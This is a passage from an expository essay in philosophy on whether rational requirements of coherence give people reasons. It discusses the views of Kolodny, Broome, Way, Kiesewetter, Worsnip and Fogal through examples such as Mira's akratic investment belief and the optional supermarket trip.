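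One might reply that we can have reasons we can't act on. Schroeder imagines a man who hates all parties except successful surprise parties. If his friends are waiting for him in the next room, he has a reason to go in, but he can't act on it because finding out about it would spoil the surprise. Kolodny's point is more general, though. The man can't act on his reason because he has to remain ignorant of it, whereas a believer who knows exactly what rationality requires still can't base her belief on that requirement.

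Way accepts that the reason for coherence should be object-given, and proposes one. If you intend to ride a rollercoaster and know that you must stand in line to do so, the reason either to intend to stand in line or to give up the ride is that standing in line is necessary for riding. This is a fact about lines and rides, which you can respond to directly. The proposal also suggests an answer to Setiya, because Way argues that object-given reasons do not transmit from ends to means. For example, evidence for a claim is a reason to believe it, but not a reason to have yourself hypnotized into believing it, even if only hypnosis would work.

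This is probably the best answer to Kolodny on means and ends, but accepting it means giving up the Reasons Claim. If you falsely believe that you have to stand in line, that can't be your reason, because it isn't a fact. You have only an *apparent* reason, something that would be a reason if your belief were true. Way concedes that people do not always have reason to do what rationality requires of them.

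In his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*, Alex Worsnip responds to Kolodny's third argument with a different view of what incoherence gives us reason to do. He argues that the incoherence of a set of attitudes is a reason to structure our deliberation so that we don't treat that set as an option. When Ravi notices that his two beliefs about taxes conflict, he has a reason to rule out keeping both and to ask which one to give up. He can then answer that question by thinking about taxes. The incoherence affects his reasoning but doesn't serve as evidence for either belief.

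This fits the way people deal with inconsistency. Critics can object that a reason to deliberate in a certain way is not a reason to be coherent, so Worsnip has changed the subject. Worsnip can answer that coherence matters because it guides deliberation. Critics can also repeat Kolodny's second argument and ask why Mira has a reason to rule out a combination of attitudes that is protecting her savings. This objection is harder to answer, because if the reason is that deliberating this way usually works well, it again supports a general policy and may not apply to Mira.

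### How Broome's answer changed

Broome stated normative requirements using "ought" when he introduced them in 1999 and for several years afterwards. This implied that people have reason to comply with them. Broome later admitted that he had no grounds for this implication and was "simply being careless". He credits the philosopher Andrew Reisner with persistently pointing this out to him.

By 2005 Broome had withdrawn the claim. In *Does rationality give us reasons?* (2005), he concluded that there are no grounds for answering "yes". In his comment on Raz the same year, he said that he knew of no convincing argument for either answer. In his 2007 paper he is similarly sceptical about the arguments, but he is inclined to believe even the medium version, on which the requirement itself is a reason. He says that Kolodny's arguments have not convinced him and describes himself as agnostic. He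 suggests that he may have failed to find an argument only because he is "not clever enough".

In the 2007 paper, Broome also rejects the theory that your beliefs can themselves be reasons for further beliefs. On this theory, if you believe that it is raining and that rain will melt the snow, those two beliefs are a reason to believe that the snow will melt, so being coherent is a way of responding to reasons. Broome objects that the theory assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone agrees that rationality connects the beliefs, but the question is whether that connection gives anyone a reason.

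In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome says he believes that rationality is normative but admits that he cannot show it. He does not think that rationality *is* responsiveness to reasons. In *Rationality versus normativity* (2021), he argues that how rational you are depends only on your mind, whereas whether you do what you ought to do also depends on the world. Suppose you ought to insure your house, and you fill in the forms and pay the premium. Unknown to you, the small print excludes houses with cedar roofs, and yours has one. Your house is uninsured, so you have not done what you ought to do, but you are no less rational than if the policy had been valid. This shows only that rationality and doing what one ought are different properties. Broome still says that rationality "may be a source of normativity", so the fact that rationality requires something of you may be a reason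 to do it.

Broome and Kolodny agree that incoherence is irrational and that no known argument shows that we always have a reason to avoid it. Kolodny concludes that there need be no such reason, while Broome believes that there is one. Broome defends his view mainly by comparing rationality with morality. He thinks that if morality requires you to do something, that is surely a reason to do it, although philosophers have found it notoriously hard to explain why. So, he argues, our failure to explain why we should be coherent does not show that we have no reason to be.

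The comparison helps Broome only up to a point. When morality forbids causing pain, we can usually point to the pain as a reason not to cause it, even without a general theory. In Mira's case, the reasons we can point to are in the café's accounts, and they would count against her belief just as much if she intended to invest.

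## Why incoherence seems wrong if there is no reason to avoid it

Calling someone irrational is a serious criticism. Etiquette and freemasonry also have requirements, but Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, points out that someone who breaches them may not have failed in any serious way. "That would be irrational" also works as advice. If Mira's brother tells her it is irrational to think she ought to invest without intending to, she will probably feel she has to do something about it. Anyone who agrees with Kolodny that there need be no reason to be coherent has to explain why this criticism and advice have force.

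Kolodny considers two short explanations and finds neither sufficient. The first is that rationality is a virtue, so calling someone "irrational" expresses a low opinion of how their mind is working. This explains why calling someone irrational is a criticism, but not why it is also advice, because we can admire a quality without recommending that anyone exercise it. In Kolodny's example, we can grant that a mafioso needs courage to carry out a dangerous killing without advising him to do it.

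The second explanation is that rationality has a basic "ought" of its own, separate from the "ought" of reasons. This would make the advice genuine, but Mira would face two "oughts" with nothing to connect them. When she wonders what to do about the café, she wants to know what she has reason to do, so it is hard to see why an "ought" unconnected to reasons should interest her.

### The Transparency Account

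Kolodny's own explanation is that the force of rational requirements comes from the reasons a person already believes she has. He calls this the Transparency Account. It starts from two core requirements, both narrow in scope:

- If you believe that you have conclusive reason to have an attitude, rationality requires you to have it.
- If you believe that you lack sufficient reason to have an attitude, rationality requires you not to have it.

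On this account, being rationally required to have an attitude is simply believing that you have conclusive reason to have it. That is a fact about your psychology, and it gives you no reason for anything. But because you believe you have a conclusive reason, it seems to you that you do. When someone points out what rationality requires of you, you feel the pull of that supposed reason.

Mira believes that she ought to invest, so she presumably believes that she has conclusive reason to intend to. The first core requirement of rationality then requires her to intend to invest. When her brother tells her this, she feels the force of the reasons she thinks she has to rescue the café. Her brother has read the accounts and knows that those reasons don't exist or are far too weak. He can still truly say that she is being irrational, without implying that she should invest.

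This fits akrasia well, because an akratic person goes against her own belief about what she ought to do. Other kinds of incoherence fit less well, and Kolodny admits that it isn't obvious how to derive means-end coherence and consistency from the core requirements. The student who intends to pass his exams may regard passing as one acceptable option among several, and not think that he has conclusive reason to pass. In that case he need not think that he has conclusive reason to study either, and neither core requirement demands that he intend to study. Similarly, Ravi has two beliefs about taxes, but he may have no opinion about how well his reasons support them.

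### The view from outside

Bridges (2009) argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that Kolodny's account fails to explain why rationality seems normative. One difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Bridges and Nadeem Hussain, is that rationality seems normative to other people as well as to the person under the requirement. On Kolodny's account, Mira's brother is only reporting that she lacks an intention she believes she has conclusive reason to have. That may explain why the remark stings Mira, but it doesn't explain why her brother would think he is criticizing her, since he knows that the reason she believes in doesn't exist.

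Kolodny published a *Reply to Bridges* in the same issue of *Mind*. One could defend the account by saying that critics put themselves in the other person's place. Mira's brother imagines believing what she believes, and from that position the missing intention looks like a mistake. But he can stop imagining this whenever he likes, and his criticism doesn't seem to lapse when he does.

Kolodny often presents the account as a claim about meaning: to tell someone what he "ought rationally" to think is to tell him what he believes he has conclusive reason to think. Hussain (2007), in *The Requirements of Rationality*, objects with a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument. Someone can agree that he believes he has conclusive reason to do something and still wonder, without misunderstanding the words, whether rationality requires it of him. If the two claims meant the same thing, agreeing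 to the first would settle the second. Way therefore restates the account as a claim about what rational requirements are, whatever people mean when they mention them.

### Apparent reasons

Way thinks that a close relative of the Transparency Account, the apparent reasons account, does better. Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder also defend it. Take Bernard Williams's example of a person who wants a gin and believes that the glass in front of him contains gin, when in fact it contains petrol. It may be rational for him to take a sip, although he has every reason not to. On the Transparency Account, this could only be because he believes that he has conclusive reason to drink. On the apparent reasons account, he need not have any belief about reasons. He believes that the glass contains gin, and if that were true, it would be a reason to take a sip. In its simplest form, the account says that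 rationality requires whatever you would have conclusive reason to do if your beliefs were true.

Way uses the example of an error theorist, who thinks that nothing is a reason for anything, to show how much the two accounts differ. She can accept rational requirements as the Transparency Account describes them, because she doesn't deny that people *believe* they have reasons. To accept them on the apparent reasons account, she would have to agree that gin in the glass would be a reason to drink, which her view rules out. Way concludes that rationality is normative on the apparent reasons account but not on the Transparency Account.

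Way uses "normative" more broadly than Kolodny does. He agrees that the man with the petrol has no reason to take a sip, but he thinks facts about reasons still explain the requirement, even if they are only facts about what would be a reason. Kiesewetter has objected that this sense of "normative" is merely technical and gives rationality no actual authority. The objection seems fair. The apparent reasons account explains why irrationality differs in kind from bad manners, but a man who learns that his glass contains petrol will not care what he would have had reason to do if it had been gin.

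Akrasia causes a further problem. If you believe you have conclusive reason to do something, then trivially you would have conclusive reason to do it if that belief were true. The simple account therefore includes Kolodny's first core requirement. But even the error theorist can accept this trivial truth, so on this account the requirement is not normative in Way's sense.

Way responds by rejecting the requirement as it stands, because he finds it implausible that rationality could require you to act on an irrational belief. He thinks a better version would apply only if you *rationally* believe that you have conclusive reason. Whether a belief is rational depends on your other beliefs, such as those about a glass or a set of accounts, and the error theorist denies that facts about such things could be reasons for believing anything.

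The amended requirement doesn't apply to Mira, because her belief is irrational. Her akrasia therefore doesn't violate it, which leaves only the belief to criticize. Perhaps that is right, and nothing is wrong with the combination except what is wrong with the belief.

### Incoherence as a sign of something else

Kolodny took up this idea in two later papers, *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007) and *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008). He argues against the belief that there are "requirements of formal coherence as such", which demand only that a person's beliefs and intentions fit together. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) he calls this belief the "Myth of Formal Coherence". He suggests that people believe the myth because incoherent people reliably have a real fault, an attitude that their reasons do not support.

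Ravi believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. Whatever his evidence is, it can't adequately support both beliefs. So at least one of them lacks adequate support, and he ought not to have it. We can know this without knowing which one it is, so the left-liberal and the anarcho-capitalist can agree that he has gone wrong somewhere. Kolodny sees no need to add that Ravi has also broken a rule against inconsistency.

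The same reasoning applies to the candidate who intends to get a job and thinks he must assassinate his rival to get it. He is right not to intend the assassination. If killing someone really is the only way to get the job, he should not intend to get it.

The proposal also fits the case of an author who believes every claim in her book and believes that the book contains a mistake. Her research may support each claim, while her knowledge of human fallibility supports the belief that she has made a mistake somewhere. If so, all her beliefs have adequate support, and their inconsistency does not indicate a fault. This case is harder to reconcile with a flat ban on inconsistent beliefs.

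The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* explain that Kolodny's denial covers means-end coherence and the consistency of beliefs, but not every structural requirement. These two requirements didn't obviously fit the Transparency Account, so each proposal fairly neatly covers what the other leaves out.

Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), extend the idea to structural rationality in general. On Kiesewetter's definition, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if, whatever the person's situation, at least one of the attitudes must go against her reasons. Ravi's beliefs about taxes fit this definition because no change in the evidence could make them all reasonable together. Someone who believes in astrology is ignoring her evidence, but her belief isn't structurally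 irrational in this sense, since it might have been reasonable if the evidence had been different.

If the reduction works, it removes most of the difficulties about reasons to be coherent. Nobody has to find a special reason to avoid incoherence, because the only requirements are to respond to the reasons one has, and it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to do that. The bootstrapping problem also disappears, because Mira's mistaken belief creates no requirement to act on it.

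### The optional trip

The reduction depends on the claim that incoherence always involves at least one faulty attitude. Broome and Way have both offered counterexamples. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your reasons allow you either to go to the supermarket today or not to go, and the only way to get there is by bicycle. Suppose that you intend to go and know that you must cycle to get there, but do not intend to cycle.

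Each of these states seems permissible on its own. You are allowed to intend the trip, and your evidence supports the belief about the bicycle. You don't have to intend to cycle, because you don't have to go to the supermarket. Yet the combination is clearly irrational, and it is a standard example of violating the means-end requirement. If none of the attitudes is wrong by itself, the problem must be how they fit together.

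Kolodny (2011), in *Aims as reasons*, and Lord reply that adopting an aim can change your reasons. Before you decided to go, you were free not to intend to cycle. Once you have decided, your reasons require you to intend it, so failing to intend it is a fault after all. This sounds like bootstrapping, though a milder kind than the one that troubled Broome. A defender can say that an intention has this effect only when the end was already permissible, so neither Mira nor the would-be assassin acquires new reasons. Even so, it is odd that a passing decision to go shopping should make cycling a duty when you could just as well change your mind.

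Kiesewetter finds the fault in the intention to go to the supermarket. Drawing on Bratman, he argues that keeping an intention you won't carry out makes you liable to waste resources, for example by writing a shopping list or turning down an invitation for the afternoon. You therefore have what he calls an economical reason not to have such an intention. That is often true, but the risk varies. Someone who has such an intention for ten minutes, and would waste nothing on it, is just as incoherent as someone who has cleared her whole day. The risk of waste also looks like a state-given reason, since it concerns the effects of having the intention and not the merits of going to the supermarket. Kolodny's doubts about state-given reasons would then apply to it.

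A similar problem arises for degrees of confidence. Suppose your evidence about some claim is vague enough to permit you to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident that it is true. It then permits you to be either 40 or 39 per cent confident that it is false. If you are 61 per cent confident that the claim is true and 40 per cent confident that it is false, each figure is permissible, but they add up to 101. Some philosophers reply that evidence never permits more than one degree of confidence. Others say that vague evidence calls for a vague degree of confidence, so neither precise figure is permissible. A defender of the reduction can give either reply, but she must then accept a contested view about evidence just to explain why the figures should add up to 100.

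### The fish and the reasons within reach

Broome has a more general objection to explaining rationality by reasons, which rests on his view that how rational you are depends only on your mind. Suppose the diner with the contaminated fish sits beside another whose fish is safe. Their minds are exactly alike and both eat, so they are equally rational. But only the first has a decisive reason not to eat, so being rational can't be the same as responding correctly to reasons.

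Kiesewetter and Lord answer that rationality requires us to respond only to reasons that are available to us, roughly those our evidence puts within our reach. The salmonella is not available to the diner, so she isn't ignoring any reason she should have responded to.

The reduction needs this restriction for another reason. Suppose the first diner believes, on excellent evidence, that she ought to eat the fish, but does not intend to, and so is akratic. If we count the hidden salmonella among her reasons, her belief is well supported by her evidence and her lack of intention is well supported by the salmonella. Neither is at fault, but the reduction depends on a guarantee that at least one is. That guarantee holds only if the same body of evidence determines both what she should believe and what she should intend.

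Kiesewetter goes further. In his review of the book, also called *The Normativity of Rationality*, Way explains that for Kiesewetter the only reasons are epistemically accessible ones. This secures the normativity of rationality, because there are no inaccessible reasons for it to conflict with. But it also implies that the diner has no reason to avoid the fish until she has some evidence of the salmonella, and most people would say that she had a very good reason and didn't know it.

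It is also debatable whether available reasons depend only on the mind. One woman sees that the pavement is wet, and another has an exactly similar hallucination. If a reason has to be a fact, only the first has the wetness of the pavement as a reason to believe that it has been raining, though they seem equally rational. A defender could say that the second woman has a different fact available, that the pavement looks wet, which supports the same belief. In their entry, Kiesewetter and Worsnip say only that the restriction "may be compatible" with Broome's view that rationality depends on the mind alone.

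Part of this dispute may be about the word "rational". Broome reserves it for coherence, but he does not deny that people ought to respond to their reasons. Epistemologists generally use it more widely and assume that someone who ignores her evidence is irrational even if all her beliefs fit together. The substantive disagreement between Broome and Kiesewetter is over whether coherence imposes any requirements of its own.

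### What makes attitudes clash

Worsnip thinks it does, and that responding to reasons is a separate and equally genuine kind of rationality. With Daniel Fogal, he describes a baseball fan who believes the Orioles will win today because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. Her belief is badly supported, but it doesn't conflict with her other attitudes. She would be incoherent only if she also recognized that her evidence was too weak.

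Worsnip explains a clash by what happens when people are fully aware of their own attitudes. Suppose the student admits to himself, clearly and all at once, that he intends to pass his exams, that he must study to pass and that he does not intend to study. If he feels no inclination to change any of this, we may doubt that he really intends to pass. For Worsnip, attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is being disposed to give up at least one of them under such conditions. People seldom examine their attitudes so carefully, so the disposition may never operate, and incoherence remains possible and even common.

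The hardest case for this view is clear-eyed akrasia. A man on a sofa may sincerely say that he ought to exercise, that he doesn't intend to and that he is comfortable with that. Worsnip's account seems to imply that either the man has misdescribed himself or he isn't incoherent. A few logicians also accept some contradictions on principle, and they aren't disposed to give up these beliefs however carefully they reflect on them.

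Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, explain the clash by how attitudes relate to the world. On their account, a set of attitudes is coherent roughly when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. Ravi's beliefs can't both be true, so they are incoherent. The account needs more work to cover akrasia, because it can easily be true that the man ought to exercise when he doesn't intend to. Degrees of confidence are also a problem, since it isn't clear what it would take for the world to fit a confidence of 61 per cent.

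Fogal has also questioned whether coherence is a matter of strict requirements. In a 2020 paper, he proposes that attitudes exert rational pressure on one another, which varies in strength and can pull in several directions at once. Believing that you are Superman and that Superman can fly puts you under pressure to believe that you can fly. If you remember trying to fly and failing, you may also be under pressure to doubt that you are Superman. How rational an attitude is depends on the balance of these pressures.

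The model fits Mira's case. Her belief that she ought to invest puts pressure on her to intend to invest, while what she has read in the accounts puts pressure on her, probably stronger, to drop the belief. We can therefore say that there is tension in her mind without identifying a single rule she has broken or deciding whether that rule has wide or narrow scope. Pressure, like Kolodny's requirements, need not be a reason, so the model doesn't by itself restore the normativity of coherence. If we accept it, we also give up the idea that certain combinations of attitudes are irrational whatever else is in a person's mind. Fogal regards that as an advantage because he thinks every general ban on such combinations has exceptions, for example when someone is not in a position to know her own attitudes.

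More recently, Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, have challenged the assumption, made by nearly everyone else in the debate, that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. A woman may believe that Lisbon is in Portugal, intend to have her hair cut and hope for snow. These attitudes don't clash, but they don't fit together either. A wide-scope requirement cannot distinguish them from a set that does fit together, because both sets comply with it. Kiesewetter's test can't either, since neither set guarantees a failure to respond to reasons. Risberg and Fogal argue that attitudes are positively coherent only if some of them support others, as Mira's knowledge of the accounts would support a decision to keep her savings.
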